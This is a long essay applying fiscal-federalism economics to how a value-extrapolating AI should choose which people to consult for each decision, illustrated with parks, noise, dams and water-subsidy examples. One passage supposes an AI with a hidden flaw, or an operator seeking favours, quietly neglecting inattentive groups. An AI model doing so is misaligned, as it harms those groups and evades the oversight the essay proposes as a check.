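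Spillovers also work differently under an agreement rule, because adding people to a base mostly adds possible objections. This is useful when the spillover is a harm, since the people downstream could stop the dam. But they might also block a smaller dam that helped the town more than it harmed them, unless the town paid them. When the spillover is a benefit, widening the base may achieve nothing. The people downstream would welcome a second stage of sewage treatment, but the town would still object to paying more for it than the town would gain. An AI that requires agreement should therefore add outsiders to the base mainly to protect them from harm, and use payments to encourage choices that benefit them.

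Yudkowsky built a similar asymmetry into his rule, and he wanted it to be strongest for idealized wishes that the actual person couldn't understand. His example is a prediction that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. This prediction might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling their lives with cheesecake. Such caution makes sense for an AI that might reshape the world, but it seems excessive for street noise and library hours, where doing nothing also has drawbacks and people can easily reverse a bad decision.

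### Whether smaller groups agree more

A narrow base makes agreement easier only if its members are more alike than people in general. Suppose 85% of people would support a proposal after idealization, and the AI acts only if 90% of the base would. If the base is everyone, the AI never acts. If people live where they do regardless of their views, a street of 200 people reaches 90% only about 3% of the time. A group of 20 reaches it about 40% of the time, but only because small groups are more often lopsided by chance. If supporters cluster together, most streets might support the proposal almost unanimously while a few oppose it, and giving each street its own base would let most of them go ahead.

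The best evidence on how people cluster by values concerns countries. Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi (2017), in *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?*, used surveys from 15 EU members and Norway about trust, religion, sexual morality, gender roles and the role of the state. They found that values differed about ten times as much within countries as between them. Giving each country its own base would therefore leave most of the disagreement inside the bases. Regional averages also varied a lot within countries, sometimes more than between regions of different countries. Smaller bases might capture some of those differences, but the surveys don't compare individual streets, and they measure what people actually think, not what they would think after idealization.

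### Measuring the trade-off after idealization

To apply the trade-off, an AI needs two measurements. One is the spillover share, *κ*, which is how much of what people care about in a choice depends on what another group does. The footprint is the starting point for estimating it, but the share depends on people's values as well as on physical effects. If better-informed people came to care more about a park across the border, *κ* would rise even if the physical effects stayed the same.

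The other factor is how much idealized values differ between groups and within them. Differences between groups determine how badly a single outcome would fit, and differences within a group determine whether it could agree on an outcome of its own. An AI that adds up strengths of preference also needs to know each group's average, because one uniform level may fit two groups well even if the members of each group disagree a great deal.

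If the AI relies on today's disagreements, it could wrongly favor either local choice or a uniform level. Suppose the two districts' present averages are 0.1 and 0.4, but would be 0.2 and 0.3 if everyone knew more about the health benefits and costs of parks. With a spillover of 0.2, the present figures favor local choice and the idealized figures favor a uniform level. The reverse is also possible, since people who agree on a slogan may discover after more thought that they meant different things by it.

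Nobody can run a full idealization, so the available evidence is indirect. *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?* found that Europeans' values became slightly more different between 1980 and 2009, while their economies grew closer together. For example, northern and southern countries both became less religious, but the northern ones changed faster. More contact and prosperity evidently don't guarantee convergence. But this is weak evidence about idealization, because living through three decades of history is not the same as learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through.

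Reflection can change what people want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people rarely have ready-made preferences in unfamiliar situations and form them by thinking about their values. It cites research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. Some disagreement in a survey may therefore come from hasty answers and would disappear if people thought a little more.

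*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) gives a more direct, though still limited, comparison. In its experiment, some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's guidance before discussing it in a group, while others used a fixed set of materials or were in a control group. The guided participants reconsidered more before the discussion. But by the end of the discussion, the average change in opinion was almost the same in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), so the guidance mainly made people change their minds earlier. The paper suggests that guidance may also prepare groups to reach a deeper consensus, measured by the distance between each group's most extreme members. The average change can't show whether this happened, because two people who each move by 0.75 points may end up closer together or further apart. The paper also acknowledges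 that some of the early movement could have come from the AI steering participants.

A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* also argues that the more we extrapolate people, the harder it becomes for their wishes to cohere, because reality limits what people can want and they differ much more when they imagine the people they wish they were. The commenter would rather find out what humanity agrees on now and extrapolate only that. This would preserve existing agreement, but it would exclude any agreement that people could reach only by correcting their mistakes. Yudkowsky thought extrapolation could make a single person's choices either less or more predictable. Someone unsure what kind of person to become may then face a million other uncertain decisions. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if they were a nicer person, predictably choose Australia.

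The AI would therefore have to estimate the idealized spread separately for each kind of decision, and it would often remain unsure. It can still compare how much welfare each mistake would lose. In the parks example with a spillover of 0.2, suppose the districts' idealized averages are equally likely to be 0.1 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.3. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, a uniform level gives 0.032 less total welfare than local choice. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, local choice gives only 0.004 less than a uniform level. Separate bases therefore have the higher expected welfare. With a spillover of 0.5, the uniform level is better for both pairs, so the AI could choose it without settling how much the districts disagree.

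## Step four: ask whether an AI that can tailor outcomes needs a small base

In the parks example, the central decider had to give both districts the same amount of parks. Oates's theorem assumes the same uniformity, and much of the case for narrow bases depends on it. But an AI that consults everyone doesn't have to treat everyone alike. It could give each street the noise rule its residents would have chosen, then adjust the rule if it disturbed the next street. An AI that consulted only the first street might never make that adjustment. If this tailoring works, narrow bases suit people no better than a wide base does, and they handle spillovers worse.

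Economists raised this objection to Oates long ago. Besley and Coate found it very hard to justify the idea that central governments provide roads, parks and airports uniformly. In *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization* (2002), Lockwood objects that Oates didn't derive uniformity from any model of how governments behave. In practice, the US federal government varies its block grants with income per person and tax effort, among other things. Lockwood also notes that a benevolent central government that can commit in advance can always copy what local governments would have done.

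Breton gives examples from Canada and France. Canada's federal government pursues different aims for its Atlantic and Pacific fisheries. It also sets minimum standards for health programs and lets the provinces vary the rest. In France, the central government can design a policy and let its local official, the prefect, adapt it to conditions in the area. Breton adds that people may want uniformity where it exists, since few would ask for the right to a passport to differ from town to town.

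### The two districts with tailored parks

Suppose a central decider knows what both districts want, maximizes their total welfare, and can set a different amount of parks and a different tax in each. In Besley and Coate's model, the best amount of parks in district *i* is then

*g*ᵢ = [(1 − *κ*)*m*ᵢ + *κm*ⱼ]*y* / *p*,

and each resident of district *i* pays a tax of *m*ᵢ*y*. The amount of parks depends on what the neighbors want as well, and more so as the spillover grows. With the same numbers as before (income and price of 1, and averages of 0.1 and 0.4), total welfare is:

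| Arrangement | No spillover | Spillover of 0.25 | Spillover of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice | −0.998 | −1.121 | −1.304 |
| One uniform level | −1.125 | −1.125 | −1.125 |
| Tailored parks, equal taxes | −1.028 | −1.102 | −1.125 |
| Tailored parks and taxes | −0.998 | −1.072 | −1.094 |

Without a spillover, an AI that can tailor both parks and taxes copies local choice exactly. At a spillover of 0.25, it builds 0.175 of parks in the low district and 0.325 in the keen one, while the taxes stay at 0.1 and 0.4. Residents of the keen district therefore pay for some of the parks next door, which they visit. Compared with local choice, welfare rises from −0.292 to −0.254 in the low district and from −0.829 to −0.818 in the keen one, so the AI doesn't have to weigh one district's loss against the other's gain.

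If the decider can tailor parks but must tax everyone equally, it builds the same parks and charges each resident 0.25. Without a spillover, residents of the low district then pay 0.25 for parks that cost 0.1. Their private spending falls from 0.9 to 0.75, while the keen district's rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The low district loses 0.164 and the keen district gains only 0.134, because people who care little about parks care more about private spending. This net loss of 0.030 puts local choice ahead, and it stays ahead until the spillover reaches just under 0.2.

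Fiscal equivalence applies here too, because giving each group the parks it wants isn't enough if another group pays for them. Lockwood finds that sharing costs also divides opinion, because even without spillovers some region with expensive projects gains when the others help to pay. An AI that deducted the time it spent on each group from that group's allowance would be tailoring taxes as well as outcomes. It could then reach the last row of the table, though it would still have to know what each group wants.

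### Local knowledge

Oates's main reply to the case for tailoring was that central governments lack this knowledge. He also pointed to political pressure for equal treatment. That pressure matters less for an AI, which doesn't run for election, though some people might object on reflection if a neighboring street got more than theirs.

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised the information problem in 1945, when he argued that no central planner could gather what people know about their own time and place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how AI could change this. In their model, a company has a head office and two local managers who each run, say, a café. A café is worth little to anyone who doesn't know the neighborhood, and head office could do nothing with it alone. As long as only the manager can hold that knowledge, the manager should own the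 café. Ownership gives the manager something to fall back on if negotiations fail, and so more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes.

Once AI turns the manager's knowledge into data that head office can hold, the result depends on how much the cafés gain from coordination. Let *L* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let *a* be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without head office. Central ownership is certain to be better if

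*L* > 1 + 3*a*.

If *a* is 0.2, coordination must make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Head office must also be able to process the information. With 100 managers and a head office that can keep track of only ten, the corresponding threshold for *L* is about 12. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, it drops to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retail. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Chains have grown for other reasons too, but the trend fits the prediction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decision-makers to keep an advantage where people's preferences are highly idiosyncratic or where the center would reply too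 late.

Oates's reply supports narrow bases less than it first appears to. A town council knows more about the town than a distant ministry does because its members live there. A narrow base has no such advantage, since the same AI studies the same residents whether it consults them alone or along with everyone else. If the AI can't tell what people on a street want, it will serve them badly with either base, which is a reason to let them decide for themselves.

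The parks example shows when poor information would make local choice the better option. Suppose the AI sees only half the difference between the districts and takes their averages to be 0.175 and 0.325, while the residents know exactly what they want. If the AI tailors both parks and taxes to these estimates, total welfare without a spillover is −1.033, which is worse than under local choice but much better than under a uniform level. At a spillover of 0.25, total welfare is −1.085 with the AI and −1.121 under local choice. The AI starts to do better than local choice at a spillover of about 0.15.

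### How well AI models predict individuals

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a person's Facebook posts and had them answer a 60-question personality test as that person. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did better with people whose scores were near the middle. They often placed people with very high or low scores too close to the average, much like the AI that detected only half the difference between the districts. This error does most harm to unusual people, who have the most to gain from tailoring.

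Personality is not the same as values, though, and models have done better at predicting policy preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 of the two main candidates' proposals. Six models trained on some of these choices generally predicted the rest better than a rule that assumed people on the left or right always prefer their own candidate's proposals. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier work in which models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their previous votes. It also reports that models can caricature groups and predict minorities less well than majorities, but detailed information about the individual reduces this bias. The models in the personality test and the Brazilian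 study are several generations old, so current ones may well do better at both tasks.

An AI can be right about most individuals and still wrong about the group. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) therefore checks a model's predictions against both each voter's reported choice and each group's total. Suppose 80 of a street's 200 residents want a noise rule and 120 don't. A model that correctly identifies 90% of the supporters but only 60% of the opponents is right about 144 people, or 72%, yet it counts 120 supporters and gets the majority wrong. Another model might misclassify 40 people on each side, which would make it right about only 60% of residents but give it the correct total. That would be good enough for setting a single rule for the street, but not for tailoring arrangements to each household.

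All of these tests compare predictions with what people say or choose, and nobody has a record of anyone's idealized answers. In the closest experiment, *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a model votes on policy proposals for people described in short biographies. It votes once as a delegate, who follows the person's views, and once as a trustee, who looks after the person's long-term interests. The two votes sometimes differ, and although researchers can check the delegate's vote against the person's own answers, those answers can't settle whether the trustee's vote was right.

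### Winning coalitions and strategic representatives

Besley and Coate agree that a well-informed, benevolent central government that could tailor policy to each district would usually do better than local governments. They look to politics for the case for local choice. In their model, each district elects a representative to a central legislature. Everyone pays the same tax, and one representative, chosen at random, sets the amount of parks in each district.

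If the legislature is uncooperative, whoever has power serves only their own district's interests. In the parks example with a spillover of 0.25, a representative of the keen district would build 0.6 of parks at home and 0.2 next door, and a representative of the low district would build 0.15 at home and 0.05 next door. Total welfare would average −1.339, well below the −1.121 under local choice. At a spillover of 0.5, the average would be −1.267, slightly better than the −1.304 under local choice, because people would then want parks in the other district as much as in their own.

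Lockwood studies a legislature with many regions and finds that the projects it picks depend too little on how much they are worth to the regions that get them. Suppose three regions share all costs equally and each wants a bridge:

| Region | Cost of its bridge | Worth to the region |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9 million | $10 million |
| B | $12 million | $8 million |
| C | $30 million | $90 million |

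A and B can vote together to build both of their bridges. Each region then pays $7 million, so A gains $3 million, B gains $1 million and C loses $7 million. No other combination would win a majority against building nothing. The legislature therefore builds B's bridge, which is worth less than it costs, but not C's, which is worth three times its cost. It would make the same choice if C's bridge were worth $900 million. If each region paid for its own bridge, A and C would build theirs and B would not.

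A cooperative legislature, whose members maximize their joint welfare, has a different problem. Suppose there is no spillover, and voters in two identical districts want to spend 25% of income on parks. The two districts split the bill, so each has a reason to elect someone who is keener on parks than its own voters. Both elect representatives who want to spend 40%, and both districts end up spending that much. This leaves everyone about as badly off as if they had lost 5% of their income. When the districts differ and the spillover is large, the district that wants less park spending instead elects someone who doesn't care about parks at all, to hold spending down.

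Strategic choices of this kind should matter less when an AI works out people's idealized values, because nobody can send a representative whose values differ from their own. The problem could return if the AI relied heavily on what people told it, since they would have a reason to exaggerate. A community might even raise its children to hold more extreme values so that its wishes would count for more.

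Whether coalitions matter depends on how the AI combines people's values. If it adds up everyone's gains and losses, A and B gain nothing by joining forces, and C gets its bridge. If it lets idealized delegates vote, they could exploit C just as real politicians would. Bargaining under the threat of a lottery would also reward malice, as Cederborg showed. Separate bases would help in the bridge example because each region would pay only for its own bridge. But an AI that can compare gains and losses between people could also avoid the problem using a wide base. Narrow bases are therefore most useful if the AI must rely on votes or bargaining because people dispute how to compare those gains and losses.

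### Meddling majorities

Tailoring can also make it easier for a majority to interfere with a minority. Suppose a town has 900 older residents and 100 students, who all live on one street. Each older resident values being able to hold late parties at $20 a year and would pay $5 a year to stop the students' parties, which the older residents can't hear but disapprove of. Each student values late parties at $30 a year.

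If the town had to set one rule for everyone, the older residents would reject a ban, because each of them would lose $20 to gain $5. But if the town can tailor its rules, it can ban parties only on the students' street. That ban would win by 900 votes to 100. It would also pass if the AI weighed stakes instead of counting votes, because the older residents would gain $4,500 in total and the students would lose $3,000.

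The ban fails if the older residents' disapproval has no weight. An AI could exclude this moral spillover by consulting only the students' street, or it could consult the whole town and filter out disapproval of how others live. The filter is more precise, because an older resident within earshot would have a real stake in the noise and would belong in the narrow base, which would then count their disapproval too. But a filter can miss some disapproval, particularly when people present it as concern for the students' health. Leaving out everyone beyond earshot would still stop most of the interference, so the small base is a useful second safeguard.

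Requiring equal treatment is another protection. Boffa, Piolatto and Ponzetto (2013), in *Centralization and Accountability*, study politicians who want to enrich themselves, in regions where some voters watch them more closely than others. Centralization reduces the total amount they take, and it makes people better off as long as the central government has to provide the same services everywhere. Politicians who could tailor services would presumably favor the regions with more watchful voters and neglect the others. An AI with a hidden flaw, or with an operator who wanted favors, could neglect inattentive groups in the same way. It would be easier to catch if it had to justify every difference in treatment.

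### Shared errors and experiments

A single system that decides for everyone can also make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of badly misreading what people on a street want. If its errors on 1,000 streets are unrelated, about ten streets will get a bad rule, and residents can notice the problem by comparing their rule with their neighbors'. If all the errors come from one flaw in how it extrapolates values, there is a 99% chance that no street gets a bad rule and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of bad rules is ten in both cases, but if every street has a bad rule, residents have no good one to compare it with.

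Separate bases wouldn't protect against faulty extrapolation if the same AI extrapolated the values in all of them. That protection requires independent systems, or people who can overrule the AI. But separate bases would prevent mistakes in how the AI weighs one group against another, because it wouldn't weigh them at all.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue for more independence of this kind. They want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harm, and they think the second goal might be compatible with some central control but the first cannot be. Reasonable communities disagree about the good life, and their disagreements don't reliably go away. The relevant knowledge is also scattered and personal, so any central attempt to define the good life would end in paternalism or authoritarian rule. They propose a market in which communities choose the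 values added to a general model. A parent might, for example, buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Groups could also copy and change a set of values, or leave.

Part of this argument repeats the uniformity assumption. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast their proposal with a regime in which one developer builds a single set of values into a model and everyone gets much the same output. An AI that tailored its answers to each community's values wouldn't fit that description. Their worry about paternalism is harder to answer, but it also applies to narrow bases. An AI that tells a street's residents they would want quiet after ten if they thought more clearly is no less paternalistic for leaving the rest of the city out of the calculation. In their proposal, people's ability to choose another provider reduces the paternalism.

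Variety between places also lets people learn from one another. If 100 streets each try a different way of handling noise and each idea has a 3% chance of being a big improvement, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be. A central AI could create this variety without local choice by assigning different rules to different streets, and could learn faster by assigning them at random. But it would probably skip ideas that it mistakenly considered hopeless, whereas residents who believed in one of them might try it on their street.

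Local choice also lets people judge their government's performance against that of others. Breton describes an argument by the economist Pierre Salmon that voters make this comparison, which puts pressure on their government to keep up. If one AI tailored everything, residents of a street with bad results would find it hard to make such a comparison. The AI could attribute every difference to their own values, and they would have no other decider to compare it with.

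### Self-government

People may want to run their own affairs even if someone else could do it better. For example, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect many people to keep wanting a human judge to pass sentence, no matter what a machine can do. They also warn that centralization may give people less reason to acquire skills, which could weaken their role in civic life. Residents who never have to settle their own noise disputes may lose the ability to do so.

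In the parks example, local choice gives lower welfare than tailored parks and taxes, so self-government would have to be worth enough to residents to make up the difference. This would be equivalent to raising incomes under local choice by about 2.5% at a spillover of 0.25, and by about 11% at 0.5. People might well give up 2.5% of their income to decide for themselves, but 11% is a lot to pay for control over parks. An AI with a wide base could take the wish for self-government into account, and would leave the decision to the residents where that wish was strong enough.

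A narrow extrapolation base gives these people only part of what they want. The residents still don't decide anything, because the AI works out what they would have decided. Someone who values taking part in decisions should prefer an AI that informs the residents and then lets them vote.

A narrow base does give the residents some independence, though. Under a wide base, the street gets the rule its residents want because the AI's way of adding up everyone's values happens to favor it. If opinion elsewhere hardened against late music, or the AI began to count moral spillovers, the street could lose its rule even if nothing there had changed. With its own base, the street would keep the rule until its residents' values changed or the music began to affect other people. When a matter has hardly any spillovers, giving residents this security has almost no downside.

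### Choices with one outcome for everyone

Tailoring is possible only when different groups can have different outcomes. A town can open one library for 20 hours and another for 60, but it can't build a dam for the people who want it and leave the river as it is for those who don't. Breton gives defense, diplomacy and exchange rates as examples of things a country can hardly provide except uniformly. The uniformity in these cases comes from the choice itself, not from an assumption about the decider. A narrow base can't give each group its own outcome, so it would only leave out some of the people who have to live with the result.

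Many choices have parts of both kinds. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) studied 876 people who had evaluated six energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Its method groups people with similar values and finds an agreement for each group. The average distance between members' views on how the policies relate to their values fell from 2.47 with one agreement for everybody to 0.84 with eight groups. One group's first choice, becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy, was another group's last.

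Eight agreements describe the residents better than one does, but the eight groups still share a landscape. If people with similar values live near one another, the municipality can adopt different policies in different areas, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest. It might let one village generate its own power and leave another to the market. But it can't build a large wind park that only one of two neighboring households can see. The method also doesn't count effects on people outside a group, so an AI would have to check the footprint before letting any group follow its own agreement.

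An AI should therefore split a decision wherever different groups can have different outcomes. When spillovers are small, as with library hours or a street's noise rule, a narrow base is a sensible default because it protects against meddling and mistakes in weighing groups, at little loss. When one group's outcome affects its neighbors, as with the parks, the AI should consult both groups and tailor the result, or charge each group for its effects on the other. When only one outcome is possible, the base should include everyone with a substantial direct stake.

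Even then, the AI can often tailor the payments. The small dam would benefit the town more than it would harm the people downstream. If the town built it, everyone on the river would have to live with the same dam, but the AI could have the town pay each person downstream for their own loss, so those who fish for a living would get more than those who rarely visit the water.

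## Step five: limit the number of bases and handle choices that interact

A town that decides about a dam also decides about sewage, roads and library hours, and each of these affects a different group of people. Olson's principle, followed strictly, gives every public good its own deciding group. An AI that built a new base for every choice would create even more groups, because a single service involves many choices. One person might belong to thousands of bases in a year.

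### What many deciding groups cost

Economists soon began to ask what so many governments would cost. Tullock (1969) discussed problems of scale in *Federalism*, published the same year as Olson's article. Breton and Scott (1978), in *The Economic Constitution of Federal States*, built a theory around the resources a country uses to run its public sector, apart from the cost of the services themselves. Citizens spend effort telling governments what they want and moving between jurisdictions, while governments spend it administering themselves and coordinating with one another. The total depends on how centralized the public sector is, so Breton and Scott use one of their models to find the division of powers that minimizes it.

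*To Fragment or to Consolidate Jurisdictions* (Baleiras 2001) sketches how such costs change with the size of governments. Salaries, offices and elections cost about the same for each government, so a country with many small governments pays more in total. Small governments are also easier to lobby. Bargaining between governments is easy when they are too small to hold out for much, hardest when a few powerful regions face one another, and unnecessary when a single government decides. These patterns are plausible, but Baleiras reaches them by reasoning and does not measure them.

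An AI would remove some of these burdens. It can work out what people want without asking them to vote or attend meetings. A base needs no offices or staff, and nobody has to move house to join one. But the AI still has to determine the footprint of each choice, which can take a lot of work even when the base turns out to be small.

Someone still has to check the AI's work, which takes time and attention. *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy* (Theuns 2021) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who asked in 1970 how citizens affected by so many units of government could give much time to any of them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a year that concern you, each with its own base. If each explanation takes three minutes to read, reading them all would take 50 hours. If the AI instead grouped the decisions under ten lasting bases and wrote a yearly summary for each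 that took half an hour to read, you would need five hours.

Separate bases also lose more than a combined one when some groups pay less attention than others. In the model by Boffa and colleagues, this is because each increase in the share of informed voters reduces what politicians take by less than the previous increase did. Suppose an AI's operator could divert $100 per resident from a base where nobody checks on it, $40 where half the residents check and $20 where everyone does. Two bases of equal size, one where nobody checks and one where everyone does, would lose an average of $60 per resident. If they were combined, half the residents would check and the loss would be $40 per resident.

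Coordination is the hardest cost to remove. Ten bases form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 1,000 bases form 499,500. One AI could perhaps track every pair, but knowing that two bases conflict doesn't settle whose values should prevail. Bases served by the same AI also wouldn't compete with each other, and Breton credits competition between governments with keeping all these costs down.

### When a middle level does best

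One way to have fewer bases is to make some of them larger without including everyone. Shani and Reingewertz (2025), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities among National and Subnational Governments*, show when a regional government does better than either local governments or a central one. In their model, resident *i* wants *Q*ᵢ units of a service and values each unit up to that amount at *V*. Units beyond it are worth nothing to the resident, who still has to pay for them. If the government provides *Q* units at a cost of *C* each per resident, the resident's surplus is

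*V* × min(*Q*ᵢ, *Q*) − *CQ*.

Each government provides the average amount its residents want, *A*. If *D* is the average distance between what a resident wants and *A*, the average surplus is

*A*(*V* − *C*) − ½*VD*.

The last term is the value lost because some people pay for units they don't want. A larger government usually has a lower *C*, because it produces more, but a higher *D*, because its residents differ more. Regional provision is therefore best if moving from local to regional saves more than it loses through the worse fit, but moving from regional to central does not.

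Suppose there are four equally large towns, and everyone within a town wants the same amount of bus service. Residents want 8 hours a week in one northern town and 12 in the other, and 28 and 32 in the two southern towns. An hour is worth $2 to each resident who wants it.

| Who provides the buses | Weekly hours | *D* | Cost per hour, per resident | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each town | 8, 12, 28 and 32 | 0 | $1.00 | $20 |
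| Each region | 10 and 30 | 2 | $0.80 | $22 |
| The whole country | 20 | 10 | $0.70 | $16 |

Regional provision saves each resident an average of $4 compared with local provision and loses only $2 through the worse fit. Central provision would save another $2 but lose another $8.

The average amount isn't the best choice in this model. Another hour is worth providing as long as the share of residents who still want it exceeds *C*/*V*. If every government followed that rule, the regions would provide 12 and 32 hours and the country 28. The average surplus would rise to $22.40 with regional provision and $18.40 with central provision, so regional provision would still do best.

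Shani and Reingewertz also consider spillovers, which occur in their model when people use a better service in the next town. A regional government can account for both towns without involving the whole country. But as in Besley and Coate's model, large differences between the towns can still favor local provision.

They illustrate how an official might use the theory by scoring education on 11 factors, from −5 for strong reasons to centralize to 5 for strong reasons to decentralize. The average is −0.45 for local versus regional provision and 1.09 for regional versus central provision, so both comparisons favor regional provision. The scores are hypothetical, and changing just one of them, for the size of local governments, from −5 to 1 would change the result to local provision.

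Cost savings alone are a weak reason to merge bases, because small bases could share an AI's work and still make their own choices, much as small towns can buy from one large producer. The better reason for a middle-sized base is that many spillovers reach beyond one town but not nearly as far as the whole world. A base for the river valley, for example, would cover nearly everyone the dam affects.

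### Two sensible policies that waste money together

Even a base that fits its own choice can choose badly if the result depends on what another base does. Suppose a valley has 1,000 idle acres of good land and 1,000 idle acres of dry land. The present price of water equals what the water is worth to its other users. At that price, farmers would lose $50 an acre each year on the good land and $150 on the dry land. Each farmed acre would also bring $80 a year to nearby villages. Farming the good land would therefore produce a net gain of $30 an acre each year, while farming the dry land would produce a net loss of $70.

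One base, made up of the farmers, the villagers and the other water users, sets the water price. Another, made up of the farmers, the villagers and the province's taxpayers, sets a farm subsidy. Cheaper water would save farmers $100 an acre at the other water users' expense, and the subsidy would pay farmers $100 an acre. Either policy alone would make only the good land profitable, but the two together would make the dry land profitable as well.

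| Policy | Good land | Dry land | Total yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Idle | Idle | $0 |
| Cheaper water only | Farmed | Idle | $30,000 |
| Subsidy only | Farmed | Idle | $30,000 |
| Both | Farmed | Farmed | −$40,000 |

Telling each base about the other's plans wouldn't be enough. Suppose the subsidy already exists when the AI consults the water base. Cheaper water would bring the dry land into use. On each dry acre, the farmers would gain $50 and the villagers $80, while the other water users would lose $100, so the base as a whole would gain $30. Taxpayers, who aren't in this base, would pay another $100 an acre in subsidy. An AI that served the water base's members perfectly would approve the change, although it would leave the valley and the taxpayers $70,000 a year worse off in total. The same problem would arise if the cheaper water came first and the subsidy second.

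Ventura (2020) describes a similar problem between a union and its members, in which each government maximizes only part of a project's value. In the valley, the taxpayers belong in the footprint of the water price once the subsidy exists. An AI that worked out each policy's footprint while ignoring the other policy would miss them.

A simple test shows which choices need a joint decision. Let *W*(*x*) be the total gain from policy *x* alone, compared with doing nothing, and *W*(*x*, *y*) the total gain from both. Their interaction is

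*I* = *W*(*x*, *y*) − *W*(*x*) − *W*(*y*).

For the water price and the subsidy, this is −$40,000 − $30,000 − $30,000, or −$100,000. Interactions can also be positive. Suppose a bridge and the road leading to it cost $4 million each. Each is useless without the other, but together they are worth $10 million. Separate bases would each refuse to spend $4 million on something useless on its own, although building both would bring a net gain of $2 million.

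### Splitting and bundling

Anyone who wants a particular decision can also change the base by changing what counts as one choice. Suppose a company wants to drill 200 wells, each worth $3,000 a year to it. Each well would lower the water table slightly, costing each of 10,000 households 50 cents a year in extra pumping. Together, the wells would bring the company $600,000 a year and cost the households $1 million, or $100 each. The households would clearly belong in the base and have good reason to refuse.

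If the company instead applies for one well at a time, and the AI ignores losses below $1 a person, the base for each application contains only the company. After 100 approvals each household is losing $50 a year, and after 200 it is losing $100, but none of the decisions included the households. The same would happen if 200 unconnected landowners each wanted one well. Counting a group's total loss would bring the households into the base, since each well costs them $5,000 in total, but they would still be left out if the AI ignored totals below, say, $10,000.

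Bundling works the other way, by bringing in outsiders who outvote the people most affected. Suppose a street has 200 residents, and a late-night bar would cost 120 of them $200 a year each in lost sleep and be worth $50 a year to each of the other 80. The residents would reject it by 120 votes to 80, and rightly, since it would leave them $20,000 a year worse off in total. The bar's backers then attach it to a playground repair across town that would be worth $20 a year, after costs, to each of 1,500 people there. If everyone has one vote, the package passes by 1,580 to 120.

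Stake weights wouldn't stop this, because the supporters would gain $34,000 and the opponents would lose only $24,000. But the playground can be built without the bar, and the interaction between them is zero, so the AI should decide them separately, approving the playground and refusing the bar. The total gain would then be $30,000 a year instead of $10,000. An offer to soundproof the neighbors' bedrooms would belong in the same decision as the bar, because it would change how much harm the bar did.

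### A people whose membership keeps changing

Political theorists have a deeper objection to choosing a new group for each decision. Song (2012), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, warns that stability becomes a problem when the demos, the people entitled to take part in a decision, includes everyone the decision affects. Theuns develops this into an argument that "floating demoi", peoples whose membership shifts, cannot govern themselves.

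The argument is that nobody can predict exactly whom future decisions will affect, so people can't know in advance which rules they will share with whom. If each demos enforces its own rules, many bodies will use force in the same place. If one body enforces all the rules, it has to apply a different set to each person, and no identifiable public can hold it to account. Either way, neighbors and trading partners can't be sure what they owe one another. Pellegrino reports the political theorist Rainer Bauböck's related view that a working democratic government needs a stable and bounded jurisdiction.

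Song also points out that people who give way in a democratic debate expect others to do the same for them later. They have little reason to expect this from a group that will never decide anything together again.

An AI can largely avoid the legal confusion, because a rule can also bind people whose values didn't shape it. A street's noise rule can apply to everyone on the street, including visitors, just as a town's parking rules do now. Frequent changes would still be a nuisance. If 101 of 200 residents favored a limit, one couple moving away could reverse it, so the AI should keep a rule for a fixed period unless the rule's effects change substantially.

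The loss of give-and-take matters less when decisions follow idealized values, because people don't have to trust one another. But it can still produce unfair results. Suppose a night-shift worker loses $100 a year from each of 20 decisions, and each time a different group gains slightly more than she loses. Each decision produces a net gain, but together they leave her $2,000 a year worse off, and no group owes her anything in return. A group that stayed the same across decisions might notice and compensate her. An AI could do so even with changing groups, if it kept track of how each person had fared across all its decisions.

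Whether the main objection holds depends on what people mean by self-government. Song contrasts liberal theorists, who tend to ask whether a person could reasonably reject a law, with democratic theorists, who insist that the people a law coerces take part in making it. Consulting extrapolated volitions can at best satisfy the liberals. Making a base permanent wouldn't satisfy the democrats, because its members still wouldn't decide anything. So shifting membership is not the main obstacle to self-government under such an AI.

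Accountability remains a serious problem. Theuns holds that a government must tell citizens what it has decided, explain and justify its decisions, and that citizens must be able to reject its reasons. People who belonged to a base for only one decision, perhaps without knowing it, can hardly demand this. A single worldwide base wouldn't solve this, since Theuns thinks citizens would find a global government too hard to hold to account. He prefers to start from existing political communities and include everyone permanently subject to their laws. An AI could likewise answer to the voters of existing towns and countries for how it drew its bases, even when a base crossed their borders.

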